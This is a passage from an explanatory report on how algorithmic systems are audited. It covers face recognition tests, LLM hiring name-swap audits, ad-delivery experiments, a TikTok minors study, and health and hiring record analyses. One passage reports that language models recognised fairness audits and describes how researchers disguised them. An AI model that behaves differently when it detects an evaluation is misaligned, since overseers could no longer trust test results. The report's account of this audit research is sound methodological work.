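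Critics have faulted NIST for using photographs that are cleaner than those from real cameras. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that photo quality mainly affects false negatives, which rise when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong angle for a very tall person. False positives mostly occur because two faces look alike, and their rate differs between demographic groups even in pristine photographs. Nobody has fully worked out whether poor photographs make that difference larger or smaller, so the criticism still has some force.

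Vendors still submit algorithms and advertise their ranks. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest one-to-many test. NIST describes the submissions as prototypes, so a buyer can't assume the installed version will perform the same way.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

The same answers can also produce very different scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

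On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The Google researchers also used a stricter rule, under which a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each variant. The same five models passed an average of 86% of families under that rule.

To see why the scores diverge, suppose a model answers a question correctly c times out of six. Its single-try score is c/6. The chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is the number of ways to pick four correct tries divided by the number of ways to pick any four:

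C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

With five correct answers out of six, the single-try score is 83%, but the chance of four correct in a row is 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of the four-in-a-row chances for all four variants, so one unreliable variant lowers the score for the whole family. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the strict rule.

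GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and a strict score of 92.4%, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly on all 16 tries. If its errors were independent, the strict score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but they were concentrated in a few questions. A person who checks each answer can rely on single-try accuracy, but a company that automates a task without checking needs the strict score.

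Other choices also change the scores. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high. The margins of error are also wide. The leader scored 92.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points, and the runner-up scored 86.9%, plus or minus 5.2. These margins come from resampling whole families of question variants, since variants of the same question aren't independent.

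The researchers first dropped 64 of 315 families because too few people could solve the original question. They then reviewed the remaining 251 and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, variants that changed the task, or wrong reference answers. There may have been so many problems partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and good models tend to be marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. Because of this selection, the scores also don't estimate how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong.

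People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the top models' accuracy on a single try. The 86% figure does not show that the models did worse than people, because people were not asked to answer 16 times.

### Validation without a pass mark

A test of software that helps to convict people needs a pass mark, unlike a research benchmark. Probabilistic genotyping software analyses DNA samples that may contain material from several people. An analyst first has to tell the software how many people appear to have contributed. The software then produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits the hypothesis that a suspect contributed to the sample with how well it fits the hypothesis that they did not. STRmix, one of the two leading products, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its makers.

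A US laboratory has to carry out its own validation study before using such software. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these studies, and at least one court has counted compliance in favour of admitting the evidence. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) checked five published STRmix validation reports from four laboratories against the standard. They concluded that all five could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's aims.

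Two of the laboratories tested the software with the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate, which makes the task easier than real casework. In a New York City study that did use estimates, analysts put the number too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and such mistakes caused several false negatives. The test sets also varied without explanation. New York used 169 two-person mixtures to measure error rates, and Maryland used 30. Close relatives share more DNA and are more likely to produce false positives, but only two of the five studies deliberately included mixtures from relatives.

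The reports set no clear level of acceptable error in advance. In Maryland's study, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%, and the report concluded that the software had performed "as expected". An earlier New York report said its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five reports used the failures to rule out any type of sample, although that is a main purpose of validation. Judges in other cases have excluded results because the sample lay outside the range a laboratory had validated.

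Jin and colleagues attribute much of this to the wording of ASB 018, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate. A laboratory can do both without measuring how often wrong estimates lead to wrong results. Jin and colleagues read every requirement as permissively as possible, so an actual assessor might have failed some of the reports. Three of the studies were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it, so the paper is better evidence about what the standard allows than about what it caused. The paper covers one product and five reports, out of roughly a hundred that probably exist, and two of its authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. Even so, the reports clearly lack pass marks and limits on use.

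### From the test to real use

New York's laboratory said that a trained analyst would recognise some of the errors and run the software again. That may be true, but the laboratory didn't test it. Tests of face recognition also leave out the people who use the software, since NIST measures algorithms and police officers decide what to do with a match. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might not have matched her, but an officer could still have prevented the arrest by comparing her with the video.

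Operators also use settings that the published figures don't cover. According to NIST, police searches have traditionally had no score threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores. If the person isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, and the outcome depends entirely on the officer who reviews it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches, at higher rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. An operator would have to test its own cameras, gallery and staff to find such problems before they affect customers.

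An accuracy test also needs a task with a right answer. Buolamwini and Gebru mention Faception, an Israeli company that claims its software can detect a propensity for crime or terrorism from a person's face. No dataset records who truly has such a propensity. A tester could use arrest records instead, but as with COMPAS, the result would partly reflect whom the police arrest, and a high score could help to sell the program. Gender classification raises a milder version of the problem. Even if all three products had labelled every parliamentarian correctly, a transgender person whose appearance didn't match the label would still have had reason to object to the software.

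## Controlled experiments on systems in use

An auditor can test a system for discrimination without knowing which output is correct, by giving it two inputs that differ in only one feature and comparing the responses. If hiring software advances an applicant called Greg and rejects one called Jamal with the same CV, the auditor can see that it treated them differently without knowing whether either man deserved an interview.

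The logic of these experiments comes from correspondence studies of human employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names about 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of roughly three percentage points. A 2022 study that sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies found a gap of 2.1 points.

### Swapping names on job applications

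Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 advertisements for entry-level US jobs, they created four pairs of applicants, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

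Only the pairs in which the two answers differ reveal anything about the names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, about the same as in the 2022 study of human employers. If names made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far a split of b against c departs from that:

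(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would push this figure above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is real.

None of the 13 models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

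Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then improved. This is possible, but only one of the models tested predates 2024. Age also can't be the only factor, because two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.0 and 0.2 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and got a different result. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The gap in shortlisting between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, with an interval narrow enough to exclude most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. But that interval is based on only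 12 applicant profiles. It also pools the five models, so the average could hide a gap in one of them.

A null result is only informative if the test could have detected a disparity had there been one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their test could by planting disparities of known size in the patient rankings. Their analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

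They also found that the models could recognize an audit. Given four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and afterwards described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias. The equal rankings don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby. To disguise the audit, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and rotated them so that each racial group had every quality level and every place in the list equally often. The models then mentioned a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time. In these disguised rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance.

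One of the researchers' checks shows how easily this kind of experiment can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to White applicants', but the two groups had been given different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

Other audits differ in their findings on gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, even when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender. Deleting the name removed nearly all the effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias when models matched applicants against a clear job description.

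*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men in estimated pay. The researchers asked five models, mostly older ones, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. However, the versions differed in more than the name, and a man might be described as "decisive" but a woman as "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 CVs, the researchers combined male names, titles and pronouns with female-coded descriptions, and vice versa. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

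These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A model could advance more women and still suggest lower pay for them, so an auditor who measures only one output shouldn't judge the whole model by it. Names are also an imperfect signal of race because they convey class and nationality too, so *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another name-swap study, uses its racial labels as shorthand for what a name signals.

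These audits also tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own prompts, while an employer's product may add other instructions, scores and cut-offs. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large US companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. A name-swap audit of GPT-5.6 can't settle such a case, because someone would have to run the experiment on Workday's software.

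### Paired advertisements

An auditor of online advertising can't choose who sees an advertisement, so the auditor changes the advertisement and measures who sees it.

On Facebook, the advertiser chooses the content, the target audience and the budget. Whenever a user in that audience is due to see an advertisement, Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, who used paired campaigns to study a later remedy, give the winning score as

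total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If Facebook predicts that men are more likely to click on a job advertisement, men will see it more often, even if the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

But an audience can be mostly male for other reasons. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, first ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience ranged from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones, probably because women cost more to reach and low bidders lost those auctions. To isolate the effect of content, they then ran advertisements with different content at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Later studies refined the design, which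 now deals with most of the rival explanations:

| Possible reason for a skewed audience | How the paired design deals with it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser targeted one group | Both advertisements target the same people |
| The advertiser's budget was too low to reach one group | Both have the same budget |
| More men than women were online | Both run at the same time |
| Rival advertisers bid more for one group | Both face the same rivals |
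| One group is better qualified for the job | Both jobs need similar qualifications (added in 2021) |

Facebook reports the gender of an audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina. They built an audience of White voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then inferred the race of the people who saw an advertisement from Facebook's reports of where they saw it. They also built a second audience with the regions swapped, in case the regions themselves affected the results.

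An advertisement's content had a large effect on who saw it. Audiences were over 80% men for bodybuilding advertisements and over 90% women for cosmetics advertisements. Among job advertisements with the same targeting, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, 75% Black for taxi jobs, and as much as 90% male and 72% White for lumber industry jobs.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software itself steers advertisements towards men or women, or only responds to differences in what they click on. They used stereotypically male and female images made over 98% transparent, so users saw only a blank white square and had nothing to react to. The audiences still differed significantly, which is good evidence that the software classified the images automatically and steered delivery from the start.

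Facebook might be able to defend the lumber result, because US law lets employers advertise on the basis of genuine job qualifications, and more men may have experience in forestry. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore paired similar jobs at companies with different workforces. They advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. They also advertised for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The ads used gender-neutral text and images.

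Suppose that women make up a share o of the qualified people online. If delivery ignores gender, the share of women who see the first advertisement (s₁) and the second (s₂) should both be close to o. An outsider can't observe o, but doesn't need to, because it is the same for both advertisements. A difference between s₁ and s₂ must come from the platform's response to the content, or from chance. To rule out chance, the auditor computes

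z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes and s is the share of women in both audiences combined. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

In one LinkedIn trial, the researchers could infer the gender of 426 people who saw the Instacart advertisement and 474 who saw the Domino's advertisement. Women were 232 (54.5%) of the first group and 233 (49.2%) of the second, which is not a significant difference (z ≈ 1.6). Only one of the nine LinkedIn trials found a significant difference, and nine trials of a neutral system would find at least one about 37% of the time. All nine Facebook trials found significant differences, and in each one relatively more women saw the advertisement from the company or industry that employed relatively more women.

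The difference between the platforms is convincing, but the LinkedIn result doesn't prove that its delivery was neutral. A trial of that size has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it would often miss a five-point skew.

The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, so Facebook could say it was doing what the advertiser wanted. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in seven of nine trials.

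*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the method to colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and for-profit colleges have a record of poor financial outcomes for graduates. The study paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that offered similar online degrees and were about as easy to get into. With neutral images, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users in all three pairs, and the difference was significant in two. The skew grew when the researchers used images like those the colleges use themselves.

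This comparison is less tightly controlled than the one for delivery drivers, because colleges also differ in reputation and in how familiar people are with them, and Meta's system could be responding to either. The evidence that the system delivered the two advertisements differently by race is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why. Because the legal doctrine of disparate impact concerns outcomes, evidence of different delivery may be enough to shift the burden of justification to Meta.

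The method also requires knowing who saw the advertisement. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) explores inferring people's demographics where no records exist, which adds another source of error.

### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

Paired advertisements show who sees a given advertisement, but a parent or regulator may want to know what a given child sees. For that, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired users instead. They created automated TikTok accounts for a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender, location and interest. There was one pair each for beauty, fitness and gaming. (They dropped a fourth pair, on politics, because its videos were too hard to classify.)

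The audit tested Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. But Article 3(r) defines an advertisement as content that someone pays the platform to promote. So if a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, but nobody pays TikTok to promote the video, the ban doesn't apply.

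The accounts spent a day watching, liking and saving videos on their topic. Then, for ten days in December 2025, each browsed for an hour a day from a German internet address and kept engaging with its topic. They saw 7,095 videos. An AI model classified 1,346 of these as commercial and sorted them into formal advertisements, posts that the creator had labelled as commercial, and unlabelled ones. In a sample of 113 videos, its classifications matched those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

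| Account | Formal advertisements seen | On the account's topic | Other commercial posts seen | On the account's topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 1 (5%) | 148 | 136 (92%) |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 2 (33%) | 240 | 154 (64%) |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | – | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 58 (19%) | 233 | 214 (92%) |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 3 (43%) | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 49 (24%) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

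Some topics are common in everyone's feed, so Solarova and colleagues subtracted a baseline, which was the topic's share among accounts of the same age with other interests. For the beauty minor, the baseline was 6%, because 5 of the 89 other commercial posts that the fitness and gaming minors saw were about beauty. Subtracting it gave a profiling effect of 86 percentage points. Across the three minors, the effect ranged from 84 to 93 points. They conclude that TikTok formally complies with the ban, but minors still get highly targeted commercial content, nearly all of it unlabelled.

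The second half of this conclusion is well supported. The first half rests on only 28 formal advertisements, too few to show that TikTok doesn't profile minors. The study's headline comparison is that profiling of minors was five to eight times as strong as profiling in adults' formal advertisements. This is also misleading, because the two sides of the comparison differ in both the user's age and the type of content. For the same type of content, adults had effects of 60 to 87 points. TikTok seems to match influencers' posts to users' interests, as it does with ordinary videos, and to make little exception for minors.

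TikTok therefore probably passes this audit under Article 3(r)'s definition of advertising, but it fails under the broader principle that nobody should use profiling to sell things to children. Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to require platforms to detect missing labels.

### Artificial users, changing systems and legal risk

Simulated users are simpler than real ones. A real teenager has several interests and often an account that is years old, and TikTok may treat such an account differently from a new one that shows only one interest. Each combination of age and interest also had only one account, so a quirk in one feed could look like an effect of age.

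Simulated users can also affect real people. Bandy calls those that do "carrier puppets", to distinguish them from ordinary sock puppets. An account that likes videos may slightly change what TikTok recommends to others, so Solarova and colleagues kept the number of accounts small.

Platforms also change over time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier simulated-account studies after three years and got significantly different findings, so an audit of TikTok from 2022 is weak evidence about TikTok today. The rerun took about nine person-months. Some conclusions also changed completely depending on the metric. Running paired accounts at the same time keeps platform changes from distorting the comparison between them, but the result can still become outdated.

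Uninvited auditors also take a legal risk. Most platforms' terms of service forbid automated or experimental accounts, and platforms may ban the ones they detect. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts may have broken TikTok's terms, but argue that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permits this for research on systemic risks. Even if they are right, the Act is EU law and does not protect someone testing a hiring tool in the United States.

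The job advertisement study avoided the problem by registering as an ordinary advertiser, following the platforms' terms and linking to real vacancies. This is safer, but it left the researchers dependent on the data platforms give advertisers. LinkedIn withholds the location of small groups of recipients, so the researchers couldn't infer the gender of 31% to 43% of the people reached in the trials for which they gave a breakdown. The advertisements also cost nearly $5,000, while Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500.

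Even a well-controlled experiment usually doesn't show what inside the system caused the result. The Facebook results could come from past clicks, biased training data or a rule that someone wrote, and each would need a different fix. Further experiments can narrow down the possible causes, as the transparent images did, but finding the faulty component usually requires access to the system.

An experiment tests only the features that its designer thought to vary. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that captions images, then learned from users that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter had tested its image-cropping software for bias before launch, but users later noticed that it kept white faces in the frame and cropped out Black ones. They investigated by posting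 their own test images.

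## Analyses of records from deployed systems

The records of a hospital or a hiring firm show what a system decided about real people, using the settings its operator chose, and sometimes what happened to them afterwards. Name-swap experiments, by contrast, use invented applicants, and accuracy tests use cases that a tester has collected.

But records often include outcomes for only some of the people. Slides from MPOG (2023), a hospital research network, describe an algorithm that predicts which emergency room patients have a blockage in the heart. Researchers trained it on three quarters of 246,265 visits and tested it on the rest. In the group with the highest predicted risk, doctors had left 45% of patients untested, and 52% of those they did test had a blockage. The records don't show how many of the untested patients had one. Researchers can't assume the rate was similar, because the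 doctors had examined these patients and may have seen good reasons not to test them.

Records seldom contain exactly what an auditor wants to measure, such as how much care a patient needs, so researchers and developers use a stand-in, such as a diagnosis or a bill. Whoever holds the records usually decides who can analyse them.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The health algorithm that Ragnedda and Ruiu use as an example of bias laundering is the best-known case of a misleading stand-in. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that helps hospitals choose patients for "care management", which gives people with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They linked the product's risk scores at a large academic hospital to the insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539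 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure across the range of scores.

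The algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimates Black patients' needs, and an accuracy test that used cost as its ground truth would have revealed almost no problem.

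To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real algorithm probably couldn't achieve that, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm has to predict. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the algorithm was trained to predict total costs, and 26.7% Black when it was trained to predict chronic conditions. The group chosen by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted costs, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would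 have done better with the cost algorithm.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, close to the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its own national data and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, they tested a version of the algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They also began unpaid work on a better version for a future release.

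Regulators soon identified the product, which the study had not named. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the product as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but it didn't address the complaint that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

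The 84% reduction comes from a trial on the developer's data and doesn't show that any hospital received a corrected product. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied "remain in use today", but did not name them. The testimony proposes a rule for public health programmes that buy such tools: developers should not be able to advertise an algorithm that predicts costs as one that predicts "health needs". A buyer could check compliance using the algorithm's outputs and a separate set of patient records, without seeing any code.

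### COMPAS and the people who stayed in jail

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, also relied on records, from a county in Florida. As with the health algorithm, the conclusion depended on the measure used. ProPublica compared error rates among defendants who did not reoffend, while the vendor, Northpointe, compared how reliable a high-risk rating was for each group.

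Both sides also relied on incomplete outcome data. The records show reoffending only among people who were free, so they can't show how people the courts kept in jail would have behaved if released.

Later researchers used the same records to test whether COMPAS was accurate enough to be worth using. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) recruited people online and gave them short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants. The participants' pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do, so the test may overstate the accuracy of human judgment. Even so, the result gives courts little reason to think that COMPAS predicts better than a group of untrained people.

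### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. (On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.)

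In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, which tested it on patients whose data were not used to develop it. In nearly 40,000 hospital stays, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. It detected 7% of the cases that doctors had missed, where an alert would help most. A meta-analysis of three external studies with 922,754 patients found an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

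Part of the problem was again that the model predicted a stand-in, in this case for the onset of sepsis. Tech Brew (2021) reports that Epic had trained the model to predict when doctors would bill for treating sepsis, which doesn't always match when symptoms begin. "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing," said Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, even though a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection.

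Epic objected that the study had skipped the validation and tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model, and that other research had reached different results. Later tests at four health systems give this some support. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in some places it did about as well as Epic had reported. But a hospital couldn't know in advance whether it was one of them, and many hospitals install such tools without testing them first.

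Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes two changes that address the criticisms. Epic trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits. Singh is one of the authors, so this was partly a re-audit by the original critics. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

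| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and this time the external results were about as good as Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) or better. The different thresholds also support Epic's point about local tuning, since Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

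Most patients the model flagged didn't develop sepsis, because sepsis is uncommon. At Michigan, about 410 of every 10,000 patients in the analysis had it. The model flagged 246 of them (60%) and about 1,630 of the other 9,590 (17%), so only 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff who respond to each alert as it comes would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one followed by sepsis within four hours.

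The study also has weaknesses that come from using records. Wong and colleagues left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The Sepsis-3 label also still depends partly on what doctors do, since a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. The new version was sending live alerts during the study, while the old one ran silently. A live alert could have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would have helped the patient meet the definition of sepsis used to score the alert as correct. But sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

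Epic has offered a better model since 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one, and 95 were using the new one.

These studies were possible because hospitals hold their own patients' records. Outsiders have a harder time getting data. Obermeyer (2025) said in testimony to the US House of Representatives, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, that records vendors commonly restrict access to data such as medical images or charge fees for it, and that federal agencies take months or years to release theirs. Obermeyer spent ten years assembling data for a study of sudden cardiac death and eventually did the work with collaborators in Sweden, where access was quicker. Obermeyer co-founded a company that assembles health data and so has a stake in the issue, though the company may exist partly because the problem is real.

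### Hiring recommendations, job by job

Hiring records are harder to get than medical ones because employers and their software vendors hold them. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

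Applicants to pymetrics's clients play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The company's researchers had already published a similar result.

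But a pooled ratio can hide large gaps in particular jobs. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 560 of 800 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0.78 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 1.00 |

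The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. When the figures for the two jobs are pooled, though, Black applicants have the higher selection rate, and the tool passes. This happens because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends most people, and most White applicants applied for the finance job, where it rejects at least half. Pooling can also hide a gap when a tool favours Black applicants for one job and White applicants for another, as Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains. It can even produce a gap when no individual job has one, if one group mostly applies for jobs where nearly everyone is rejected.

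Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately. They counted a gap as adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Some positions would meet them by chance when hundreds are tested, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 10.6%. The positions with adverse impact attracted many applicants, so they received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of the group's applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

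This is strong evidence that the pooled result was misleading, but it doesn't show that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but an employer can still defend a selection method that serves a business need. The researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done in the jobs. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups, so the true rates could differ. In Stanford HAI's summary, the researchers go further than in the paper and claim that such tools "increase racial bias". Supporting that claim would require knowing how the same employers would have chosen without the tool, which the records don't show.

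An earlier audit, which pymetrics funded, had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings could be correct, because a model can meet a constraint on its training data and still produce a gap among the people who apply. Detecting that gap requires records of real applications. New York City's guidance on audits of hiring tools appears to allow a vendor to pool data from several employers, so a tool with gaps like these might pass an audit.

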